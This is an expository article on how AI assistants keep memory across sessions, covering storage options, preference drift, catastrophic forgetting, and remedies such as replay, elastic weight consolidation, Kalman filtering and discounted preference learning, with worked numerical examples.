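# Continual learning across sessions: how AI systems store interaction histories and learned preferences

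## What an AI system keeps between sessions

Continual learning means that a machine-learning system receives persistent updates while it is deployed, wherever those updates are stored. For an assistant that talks with the same person over weeks or months, this means that something kept from one conversation changes the next. A chatbot that adds a line to a notes file and reads the file in the next session is a continual learner, even though its underlying model hasn't changed. A model that starts every conversation from nothing doesn't qualify, even if its maker replaces it with a newer one twice a year. The updates don't have to be improvements, so a system that stores mistakes and acts on them for months is also a continual learner.

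### Why a session starts blank

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training and usually shared by all users, and on its context window, which is the text it can read while producing an answer. Chatting adds text to the context window but does not change the weights. When a session (one continuous interaction) ends, the software clears the window, so the next session starts with the same weights and none of the earlier text.

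Even within a session, the continuity comes from the program around the model. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide, so the program has to resend the earlier messages with each new one to continue a conversation.

While a model reads, it caches intermediate results for each piece of text to avoid computing them twice. Researchers often call these stored results memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes them as short-term because they are limited by the size of the window and the length of the session. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they become long-term only when software saves them and loads them again later. A larger window allows a longer session but carries nothing over to the next one.

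Learning across sessions needs a store that persists after the session ends and a procedure for writing to it and reading from it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, credits memory with turning a stateless text generator into an adaptive agent. That is fair, but deciding what to write in the store is harder than providing one, as a small example shows.

In March, a user asks her assistant for short answers while she is at work, between meetings. In October, she is studying statistics in the evenings and wants long explanations with every step written out. Her preference may have changed, or it may always have depended on what she was doing, and in March the assistant had only seen her at work.

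### Four places to keep it

The simplest store is the transcript. Anyone with access to the log can read it, and so can the model once software puts the text back into its context window. Adding to the transcript takes almost no computation, but months of conversation either overflow the window or make every answer slower and more expensive. The operator can undo something by deleting the passage, but any notes a model has already written from it remain. A transcript's great advantage is that it preserves the user's requests in their original wording.

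A model can also condense past sessions into written notes, either as short lines such as "prefers short answers" or as a profile, a compact description of one user. The user can read these notes if the product shows them. Updating a note takes one more model call or a short manual edit, and deleting or rewriting the line undoes the change. Han and colleagues rate external stores of this general kind strongest on provenance (the record of where an entry came from), permissions and deletion logs, and they rate memory inside the model weakest on auditability and deletion. Their ranking is a judgement based on a literature survey, not a measurement, but it follows fairly directly from the fact that people can read text. They also warn that once a conversation has been reduced to a summary, a later search may return something plausible instead of the evidence needed to check it.

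A search index, one of two kinds of numerical store, holds an embedding for each note or passage. An embedding is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. People cannot read the lists, but each one points to a text that they can read. To update the index, the system computes an embedding for the new text, and it can undo the update by deleting both.

A user vector has no readable text behind it. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, describe LINEUP, a method that fits just eight numbers to each user. At certain layers of the model it changes the internal values *h* to

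*h′ = h + a·V·c*

where *c* is the user's eight numbers, *V* is a table of corrections that all users share, and *a* selects the positions in the text where the correction applies. The system computes a first guess at *c* from the user's history, then adjusts it on examples from that history while everything else stays fixed. Across six benchmark tasks in classification, rating prediction and text generation, LINEUP beat eight baselines on all 12 measures. These were tests of predicting a user's outputs from past records, so they do not show how the code would fare with someone who changes her mind between sessions. An update is cheap, a brief fit of eight numbers. But nobody can point to the number that stands for brevity, and removing one preference means discarding the vector or fitting it again without the offending record. The history also has to stay available in some form, because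 LINEUP uses it to pick which shared components to apply.

The last place a system can store what it learns is its weights. Training the shared weights on users' conversations makes the learning available to everyone at once, but nobody can tell from the weights what came from which user. Each update requires a training run. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) argue in *Separable Expert Architecture* that removing one person's data from shared weights is computationally infeasible without retraining.

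The alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, which an operator can store separately for each user. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight table *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers together. A model has many such tables, and the private adapter that Sui and colleagues used for comparison has 4.19 million parameters per user. *SPRInG* (2026), which pairs an adapter with a small buffer of retrievable text, puts the adapter at 12.33 MB in 32-bit numbers, or about 6.2 MB in 16-bit, and the buffer at roughly 0.3 MB. At 12.33 MB each, adapters for a hundred million users would take up about 1.2 petabytes.

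An adapter is no easier to read than shared weights, and updating it still takes training, but deleting the file undoes it. Schneider and colleagues designed their system around this, keeping all of a user's personal data in one directory of 2 to 5 MB and none in the shared weights, so that deleting the directory erases the user. They tested it on two fairly small models with four invented users. However, an operator can't edit the file to remove a single preference, such as one for short answers. When the operator moves to a new base model, the personal adapters also have to be made again, presumably from saved examples, so an operator who wants to keep the adapters will probably keep some text too.

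### From a remark to a stored preference

The memory cycle for any type of store is to record, extract, consolidate, retrieve, apply and revise information. Published systems divide these steps differently, and some systems skip steps.

Recording saves all or part of the session. Extraction then picks out what might matter later. In the example, it determines whether "between meetings" makes it into the note. A preference can be stated, as when the person says "Keep it short," or inferred, as when the system records that she likes brevity because she rarely asks a follow-up after a brief answer. Systems also differ in how much they write. According to Han and colleagues, eager writing misses little but accumulates noise and private data, while selective writing uses fewer resources but can lose a rare fact that later matters.

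Consolidation is a background step that merges, rewrites or compresses what recent sessions left behind. Many agent systems rewrite their notes after every interaction, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which this can make the notes worse. When agents working through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles (abstract pattern tasks) could choose to retain, delete or consolidate, they mostly kept the original episodes and did better than agents that had to consolidate. The experiments tested the models of the time, and on lessons about puzzles rather than preferences. But the same mechanism applies to stored preferences, because each rewrite is based on the previous one and a condition omitted once is missing from later versions.

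Retrieval chooses which entries go into the current session. The usual methods look for entries similar to the current question by matching words or comparing embeddings. A question about the central limit theorem is not much like a note about answer length, so a similarity search may well miss the note. A system that loads the whole profile every time has the opposite problem, because it includes the March note when the user asks the October question. Han and colleagues want retrieval to consider the task, the date and the reliability of the source as well as similarity.

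To apply a memory, the software places the retrieved text in the context window or activates the user's vector or adapter. With text, the model must interpret how an old note applies to the current question, and it can ignore a good note or follow a bad one. A vector or adapter gives the model no text to interpret or reject.

Revision changes entries already in the store. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) groups revision methods by what decides the changes. Some systems use fixed rules. MemoryBank, for example, adjusts the strength of its entries over time according to a forgetting curve borrowed from psychology. Others prompt a language model to merge entries or resolve conflicts between them. In a third group, the agent itself decides when to revise, merge or prune entries.

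Small errors matter because the cycle repeats. Han and colleagues warn that an invented fact, once written to memory, can become a lasting false belief, and they want designers to treat writing to memory as a high-impact operation instead of passive logging. A mistaken note that a user prefers brief answers could even create evidence for itself. The assistant answers briefly, the user gives up asking for more, and the log fills with brief exchanges.

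### What people put into the cycle

People guide these systems by giving instructions ("short answers, please"), correcting answers ("no, I wanted the derivation"), rating answers with a thumb or a number, and choosing between alternatives. These methods give the system different amounts of information. An instruction names the behaviour and sometimes the circumstances in which it applies. A correction shows at least what was wrong. A rating gives only a degree of approval. A choice shows only which of two answers the person preferred, so the system has to infer the reason.

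Learning from ratings is much older than chatbots. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns a function *Ĥ(s, a)*, its prediction of the rating *h* the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. In their experiments this was a weighted sum, *w·f*, of features *f* describing the situation and the action. The learning rule is short:

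*w ← w + step × (h − w·f) × f*

When the trainer gives a rating, the weights change slightly to bring the predicted rating closer to the actual one. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the trainer presses no key, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. Other systems that learn from users might likewise avoid treating silence as approval.

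Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by rating their behavior, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with other published methods. One took 120 games to reach 50 lines, and others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands but had learned nothing in their first 500 games. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to rate each action, so the program spread each rating over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the others or slightly better. *Deep TAMER* (2017) later added deep learning to the method, and after 15 minutes of training its agents matched or beat their nine human trainers at a bowling game.

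TAMER is relevant here because it stores a model of one person's approval, the vector *w*, which the agent can act on after that person has left. However, each run trained a new agent and nobody returned to an earlier one, so the experiments had no sessions in the sense used here.

Knox and Stone also compared ratings with advice, meaning a suggested action for a stated condition. They granted that advice is richer, but in 2009 people mostly had to write it in code. They added that a trainer often knows an agent did well without knowing why. Language models have largely removed the need for code, but people still often don't know why an answer worked. A system also can't tell from a thumbs-up on a three-sentence answer whether the user liked its length, content or timing.

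### When the answer comes out the wrong length

Four different failures can give this user an answer of the wrong length, and each needs a different repair.

Suppose that the day after her request in March, she asks another work question and gets a full page. If the assistant kept nothing, it lost the context of her request when the session ended, so there is no bad record to correct. She can repeat the request, but it will work only until she closes the window, and she will have to repeat it the next day.

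Suppose the assistant learns through a personal adapter, and in October the operator trains that adapter on her evening statistics sessions. On Monday, the answers she gets at work are long instead of short. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or abilities because new training overwrote the weights that carried them. When context is lost, the system behaves as it did before she first used it, whereas here the new training caused the loss. If the operator saved the September adapter, loading it should bring back the short answers. When the same thing happens in shared weights, the loss can affect people who have never studied statistics.

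The other two failures, stale memories and wrong inferences, can produce the same behavior. She asks about hypothesis tests and gets three sentences because her profile includes the note "prefers short answers". If she used to want short answers everywhere and no longer does, the note was correct when written and is now a stale memory. If she only ever wanted them at work, the note was too broad from the start, which makes it a wrong inference.

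A stale note needs replacing, while a note that was too broad needs a condition added, so a system that confuses the two will make things worse. If it replaces a note that was only too broad, the profile will contain "prefers long explanations", which will annoy her on Monday morning. The system can't tell which case it has from the October session or the date on the entry. It could find out from her next session at work, where a changed preference would also show up, from the original March request if anyone kept it, or by asking her.

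There is some evidence that one person's needs vary a good deal from request to request. Sui and colleagues took users' personal adapters and measured how much strengthening each of eight shared components would help or hurt on individual queries. The effects were more similar within a user than between users, so they were partly specific to the user. Yet on two classification tasks, differences between the same user's queries accounted for 82.7% and 61.3% of the variation. Classification is very different from choosing how long a statistics explanation should be, but the result is still a reason not to treat one unusual session as a change in the user's preferences.

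The phrase "preference drift" covers two things, which writers do not always separate. One is a change over time in what the person wants. Knox and Stone described something close to this in 2009, when they called the trainer's ratings "a moving target". They suspected that people expect more for the same approval as the agent improves, but said they had not tested this. Their case is slightly different, since a trainer can raise her standards while still wanting the same behaviour.

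In the other sense, the system's record changes while the user's preferences stay the same. "Short answers when she is between meetings" might become "short answers at work" in one consolidation, "prefers short answers" in the next, and "dislikes detail" by the summer, even though the user has said nothing about it since March. In both cases the gap between the profile and what she asks for widens, so measuring the gap does not show whether the user or the record changed.

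## Theory: how much weight old evidence should keep

Evidence from a new session may contradict what the assistant has stored, so its designer has to decide how much the older evidence should count. If it counts too little, a week of statistics lessons can erase what the assistant learned at work. If it counts too much, the assistant keeps giving short answers long after the user has stopped wanting them. Models small enough to work out by hand show how both failures arise and why fixing one can make the other worse.

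### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Take a model that predicts a number *y* from two inputs:

*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*

Both weights start at zero. The model learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. Task A is a single example with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 1. The inputs are equal, so the two weights rise together until training stops at *w* = (0.5, 0.5).

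Task B is another single example, with inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 1. The model predicts 0.5, so *w₁* has to rise. The second input is zero, so *w₂* has no effect on the error and doesn't change. Training stops with the weights at (1, 0.5). The model now gets task B right, but it predicts 1.5 on task A.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights (1, 0) give the correct answer on each. Training did not find those weights because reducing the error on task B did not require lowering *w₂*. A model can therefore forget without having run out of capacity.

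Learning a new task can require forgetting an old one. If we add a third task with inputs (0, 1) and correct answer 1, no pair of weights fits all three. With a third weight on the product *x₁x₂*, the weights 1, 1 and −1 solve all three tasks. Large models have the same limit in principle. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a small model trained close to saturation must overwrite old information to absorb new information.

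In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that new learning in a neural network can wipe out old learning. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning, but most thought the effect was mild. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it knew them all, then trained it on the sums that include a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list much more gradually.

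Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. The networks could also get worse at distinguishing those items from new ones as they learned more. Adding units didn't remove the interference, which fits the two-weight case.

French traces this forgetting to a network's single set of shared weights, which also let it generalize. Adding an entry to a lookup table doesn't change the others, but the table can't handle a case it doesn't contain. A learner has to respond to new input without letting it destroy what it already knows, a problem researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

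The damage depends on how the tasks are related. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed linear models that have enough weights to fit every task at once. If θ is the angle between two tasks, the worst-case forgetting after one pass through both is proportional to

*cos²θ × (1 − cos²θ)*

This is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). If task B had used the inputs (1, −1), at right angles to task A, learning it would have left the prediction on A at exactly 1. One person's work questions and study questions probably fall somewhere in between, since they partly overlap.

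Returning to old tasks reduces forgetting. If the two-weight model trains on A again and then on B, its prediction for A ends at 1.25 instead of 1.5, and another round brings it to 1.125. Evron and colleagues prove that when tasks recur in a fixed cycle, and some set of weights fits them all, forgetting shrinks towards zero. They give the alternation of weekdays and weekends as one example of such a cycle.

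They have no such guarantee for tasks that come only once. They construct a sequence in which each task closely resembles the previous one, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the others. By the end, the model has lost nearly everything it learned, so small differences between consecutive tasks don't protect against forgetting.

### Replay, new parameters and penalties

The two-weight case suggests three fixes. The model can keep training on task A while it learns B, it can learn B with weights that A doesn't use, or training can penalize changes to the weights that A needs.

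Replay mixes old examples into new training. If the operator saved the example from task A and trains on both tasks together, only (1, 0) removes all the error, so training ends there. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new memories first and later reinstating them so that the slower-learning neocortex can take them in gradually.

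French describes an experiment with rats that illustrates the value of mixing. The rats learned to press a lever for food after a certain delay. Some learned a 40-second delay and then an 8-second one, and when the delay went back to 40 seconds, their earlier training didn't help them relearn it faster. Rats that had learned the two delays mixed together could later switch quickly between them.

Replay requires somebody to keep the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, object that the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks. For a personal assistant, the more serious problem is that this data consists of the user's conversations. An operator that wants to replay her March sessions in October has to keep them until then, and if she deletes her history, it can no longer be replayed to protect the assistant's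 learning from being overwritten.

A language model offers a way around the archive, because it can generate text that resembles its own training data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before new training and draw replay samples from that copy. They then minimize

*total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data*

where λ sets how much the old behaviour matters. In one version, the loss on replayed data measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from those of the frozen copy. This constrains what the model answers and leaves the individual weights free to move. In the two-weight case, it would mean holding *w₁ + w₂* at 1, which still allows the step to (1, 0).

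Self-generated replay removes the need for a transcript. But if the samples are good enough to preserve a user's preferences, those preferences remain in the model after the operator erases the log.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget an early task even when it retrains on all past data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. A request that a user made once in March, followed by months of messages on other subjects, might be forgotten in this way, though the proof concerns a simplified data model and not conversations.

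The second repair gives task B its own weight. It freezes *w* at (0.5, 0.5) and adds a number *v* to the prediction whenever the model works on task B. Training sets *v* to 0.5, and the model then predicts both tasks correctly. But the software must know which task the model is working on. If it leaves *v* switched on for task A, the prediction is 1.5, which is the error the extra weight was supposed to prevent.

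The third repair is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. After task A, EWC stores the trained weights and an estimate of how much task A depends on each of them. While learning task B it minimizes

*L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*\_A,i*)²*

Here *L_B* is the loss on task B, *θᵢ* is the current value of weight *i*, and *θ\_A,i* is its value after task A. *Fᵢ* is the weight's importance, and λ is the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

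They take *Fᵢ* from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which near a trained solution measures how sharply the loss curves when the weights move. In the two-weight model, with half the squared error as the loss, the full matrix for task A has a 1 in all four places. The diagonal form keeps only two of these numbers, *F₁* = 1 and *F₂* = 1. With λ = 1, training on task B minimizes

*½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²*

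Nothing pulls *w₂* away from 0.5. The new task pulls *w₁* towards 1 and the spring pulls it back towards 0.5 with equal force, so it stops at 0.75. The model predicts 1.25 on task A and 0.75 on task B, an error of 0.25 on each.

Changing λ only shifts error between A and B. The error is 0.5/(1 + λ) on A and 0.5λ/(1 + λ) on B, which always add up to 0.5. With λ = 3, the errors are 0.125 on A and 0.375 on B.

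The full matrix does better because the two numbers off its diagonal record that the weights can compensate for each other. The penalty becomes

*½((w₁ − 0.5) + (w₂ − 0.5))²*

and raising *w₁* by 0.5 while lowering *w₂* by 0.5 now costs nothing. Training reaches (1, 0) and both tasks come out right, without a stored example. For this model the full penalty is simply the loss on task A written in another form.

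The full matrix is too large to use in practice. For the private adapter of 4.19 million parameters that Sui and colleagues used as a comparison, the full matrix would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the diagonal has 4.19 million.

The diagonal form can still work well when a network has many spare weights, because a solution to the new task then probably lies close to the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, making each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same new order. With ordinary training, the network lost the first task as soon as it began the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming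 catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

In a harder test on ten Atari games, the agent with EWC learned several games in sequence, while the agent without it never learned to play more than one. The EWC agent still scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to weights that their importance estimate marked as irrelevant. The noise lowered the score, and they concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter.

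### A preference that moves

In all of these cases the old answer is still correct, so losing it is a mistake, but an old preference may be out of date.

Suppose the user has a preferred explanation length, a single number that nobody can observe. Between sessions, it drifts by a random amount with variance 0.2. Each session gives the assistant one noisy measurement of it, perhaps from how often the user asks for more detail, and the noise has variance 2. Before the first session, the assistant's estimate has variance 1, where a larger variance means less certainty.

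The standard method for tracking such a quantity is the Kalman filter. It updates the estimate after each session:

*new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)*

*K = P / (P + 2)*

*P* is the variance of the estimate just before the session, and the 2 is the noise variance. *K*, the gain, is the share of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. After the session, *P* shrinks to (1 − *K*) × *P*, and then the drift adds 0.2 before the next session.

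In the first session, the gain *K* is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. The variance falls to 0.67, the drift raises it to 0.87, and the gain in the second session is 0.30. The gain then falls to 0.29 and 0.28 before settling at about 0.27, where each session removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds.

If her preference changes once and stays changed, each session closes 27% of the remaining gap, so about 0.73ⁿ of the original gap is left after *n* sessions. The fraction first falls below a tenth after the eighth session.

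A filter that assumes no drift never adds the 0.2. Its variance keeps shrinking, and its gain in session *n* is 1/(*n* + 2). If her preference changes after 20 sessions, the filter absorbs *m*/(*m* + 22) of the change over the next *m* sessions. That share reaches 90% when *m* is 198.

| Sessions since the change | Absorbed if the filter allows for drift | Absorbed if it assumes no drift |
|---|---|---|
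| 1 | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% |
| 8 | 92% | 27% |
| 20 | over 99% | 48% |
| 198 | effectively 100% | 90% |

At one session a week, that is the difference between two months and nearly four years. The slower filter averages all the evidence it has, which is correct if the preference never changes.

The fixed filter is more accurate when the preference stays the same. After 20 sessions, its expected squared error is about 0.09. The filter that allows for drift keeps reacting to noise, and its squared error settles at about 0.31. If she is tired one evening and wants everything in two lines, that filter moves its estimate by 27% of the gap between what it predicted and what it observed, while the fixed filter moves its estimate by 4%.

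The result depends heavily on the drift variance, which nobody can measure directly. If the designer sets it to 0.02 instead of 0.2, the steady gain drops below 0.10 and the filter takes 24 sessions to absorb the same change. The gain depends only on the assumed variances, not on the observations, so a large change takes as many sessions to absorb as a small one. The filter also treats drift as random, although an assistant's own answers could change what a user wants.

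### When the evidence is a choice between two answers

A person who picks one of two answers doesn't supply a number for the filter to average. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the probability of choosing *a* over *b* to

*P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))*

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. To learn from a record of choices, the system looks for scores that make those choices likely.

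The ordinary model gives every choice the same weight, however old it is. If her preference has changed, the old choices contradict the new ones, and the model can explain the contradiction only as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the scores change over time and discount older choices. Their method, non-stationary DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In terms of the scores, it minimizes

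*loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))*

*T* is the present, *t* is the time of the choice, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The newest choice, made at time *T* − 1, has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.9, a choice made ten sessions before that has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Suppose she chose the shorter answer once in each of 20 sessions, then began choosing the longer one. With this discount, six new choices outweigh the 20 old ones. Without it, she would need 21. The steady Kalman filter also discounts old observations, but faster. Each observation loses 27% of its weight per session, so one that is ten sessions old keeps only about 4% of the newest one's weight.

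Son and colleagues also derive a value for γ:

*γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))*

*B* is an upper limit on how far the true preferences can move in total, *d* is the number of features that describe an answer, and *T* is the number of time steps. With *B* = 8, *d* = 8 and *T* = 100, γ is 0.9. A larger *B* lowers γ and shortens the memory. But the formula assumes *B* is known, which raises the same difficulty as the drift variance.

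Allowing for drift also takes more data. In their analysis, the upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one shrinks as *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of choices, compared with the usual *n*^(−1/2) for stable preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many choices instead of four times as many.

Their experiments used only simulated drift. In one set, they labelled the earlier choices with one automatic scoring model and the later ones with another. In another, they gradually blended survey answers from the United States into those from Brazil, Japan or Germany. When most preferences flipped shortly before the test, discounting beat the undiscounted methods by up to 20 percentage points. When there was little or no change, it performed about as well as ordinary DPO.

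They also tried writing the time of each choice into the prompt while weighting all choices equally, but this barely helped. This is weak evidence that putting dates on old entries may not be enough, since the test involved training a 2023 model, not reading notes. The experiments also concern shifts between scoring models or national populations, and one person changing her mind gives a much smaller and noisier signal.

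### Why protection and updating conflict

The methods for preventing forgetting and the methods for following a preference have the same quantity at their centre, which is how firmly the system holds on to the past. For a single weight, EWC moves this share of the way from the old value to the new one:

*share moved = H / (H + λF)*

*H* is the curvature of the loss on the new task. In the two-weight example, both *H* and *λF* were 1, so *w₁* moved halfway from 0.5 to 1. The Kalman gain has the same form, with certainty (one divided by the variance) in place of curvature. In the first session, the observation has a certainty of ½ and the prior estimate a certainty of 1, so the filter moves its estimate ½ / (½ + 1), or a third, of the way to the observation.

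The match arises because Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive their penalty from Bayes' rule, using what the network learned from task A as the prior for task B.

The two methods differ in how the weight they give old evidence changes over time. A Kalman filter that allows for drift reduces that weight slightly before each session. EWC adds another penalty after every task and never relaxes the earlier ones, so its parameters become steadily harder to change, much like the estimate in the filter that needed 198 sessions. This suits arithmetic, which stays the same, but a user's preference for short answers may change.

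Replay can have the same effect. If the operator mixes the user's March conversations into the October training, the model learns her March preference again, as though she had just repeated it. *Forget Forgetting*, a 2025 study of replay with abundant memory, describes a related problem in image classification, where a large store of old examples reduced forgetting but also made the network less able to learn new tasks.

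A single setting for everything an assistant knows is therefore a poor compromise. The assistant would do better to hold the rules of statistics very firmly, the user's profession fairly firmly and her preferred answer length loosely. This is easy with text memory, because software can give each entry its own rate of decay. It is much harder with shared weights, because the same weights store all three.

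### A changed preference or a changed situation

Now suppose the user always wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, and her sessions alternate between the two. Call the short answer 0 and the long one 1. The Kalman filter that allows for drift, whose only input is the sequence of observations, eventually predicts 0.42 on average just before an evening session and 0.58 just before a work session, so it leans toward the wrong length every time. A constant guess of 0.5 would do better, and a higher gain would make the predictions worse, because the most recent session is always of the other kind.

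Her preferences never changed in this case. The system's mistake is to track one number where there are two, and keeping a separate estimate for each situation would fix it. But the system would first have to find out that there are two situations, which it may not be able to tell from her behaviour.

If a user wants short answers in 20 sessions at work and then long answers in five evening sessions, the user's preference may have changed, or it may always have depended on the situation. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every session so far, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. Another 50 evening sessions with long answers wouldn't either.

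Kirkpatrick and colleagues faced a version of this problem with their Atari agent, which had to work out which game it was playing. They gave it a model that assigned each stretch of play to a known game, or to a new one if no known game explained the screen well. Telling the agent the right game improved its scores only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another. A user's context may be harder to infer, because a question about confidence intervals may read much the same between meetings as it does at nine in the evening.

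Weighting old evidence by its relevance to the current request, instead of by its age, avoids part of the difficulty. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, point out that two remarks on the same topic can reflect different states of the user, one of which she may have left behind. They score each past turn *c* by how much it improves the model's prediction of the right answer *a* to a question *q*:

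*score = log P(a given q and c) − log P(a given q)*

If a remark from March raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is about 1.1, however old it is. A remark that only shares vocabulary with the question scores near zero. On a Monday morning, the March remark could therefore outrank everything she has said in the evenings since.

The formula requires the right answer, which the assistant doesn't have when the question arrives. Qin and colleagues compute the scores on training questions with known answers and train a model to predict which turns are worth retrieving. When a real user asks a question in October, the right length for the answer is in doubt, and somebody has to settle it before the score can be used to determine which of her earlier remarks still applies.

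## Experiments on forgetting when a model's weights are updated

The two-weight model lost its first task because nothing in the training for the second one protected it. Language models have billions of weights and many more abilities to lose. The standard way to measure this loss is to test a model on abilities it already has, train it on a new task, and then test it on everything again. Researchers need to measure both the gain on the new task and the drop on the old ones, because a model that learned nothing from the training would also show no drop.

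In an early experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to composing headlines with required keywords. BLOOMZ-7.1B's reading comprehension score fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects where guessing scores about 25%, LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1%. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B with extra training on 52,000 varied instructions, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%.

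These models are long obsolete, and the study used only one task order and one learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each training step. Later experiments suggest that the choice of learning rate matters a great deal.

### Two ways to teach the same task

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives a supplied answer to a question. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is on-policy because the current model produced the training text, whereas fine-tuning on answers from a person or another model is off-policy.

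Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (picking the right software call for a request). They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. In the reinforcement learning runs, the models received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

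Models forget more when they are trained harder on a new task, whatever the method, so comparing one run of each method would show little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores each method reached at a given level of new-task performance. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better on all four tasks. Old-task scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas with supervised fine-tuning they fell. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on old tasks.

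### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on questions from the new task. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))*

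The sum is over the possible answers *y*, where *p* is the original model's probability for an answer and *q* is the trained model's. The result is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every answer, and it grows quickly when the trained model almost never gives an answer that the original model often gave.

Suppose the original model answers a statistics question briefly half the time and at length half the time. After training, it gives the long answer with probability 0.9. The divergence is

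*0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51*

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training pushes the long answer to 0.99, the divergence rises to 1.61. The order matters too. With the two models swapped, the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

To test the prediction over many runs, they used a small network that could recognise clothing and tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much clothing recognition the network lost, and the same curve fitted both training methods. In the language models, it explained 71%. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, even when weighted by Fisher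 information as in elastic weight consolidation.

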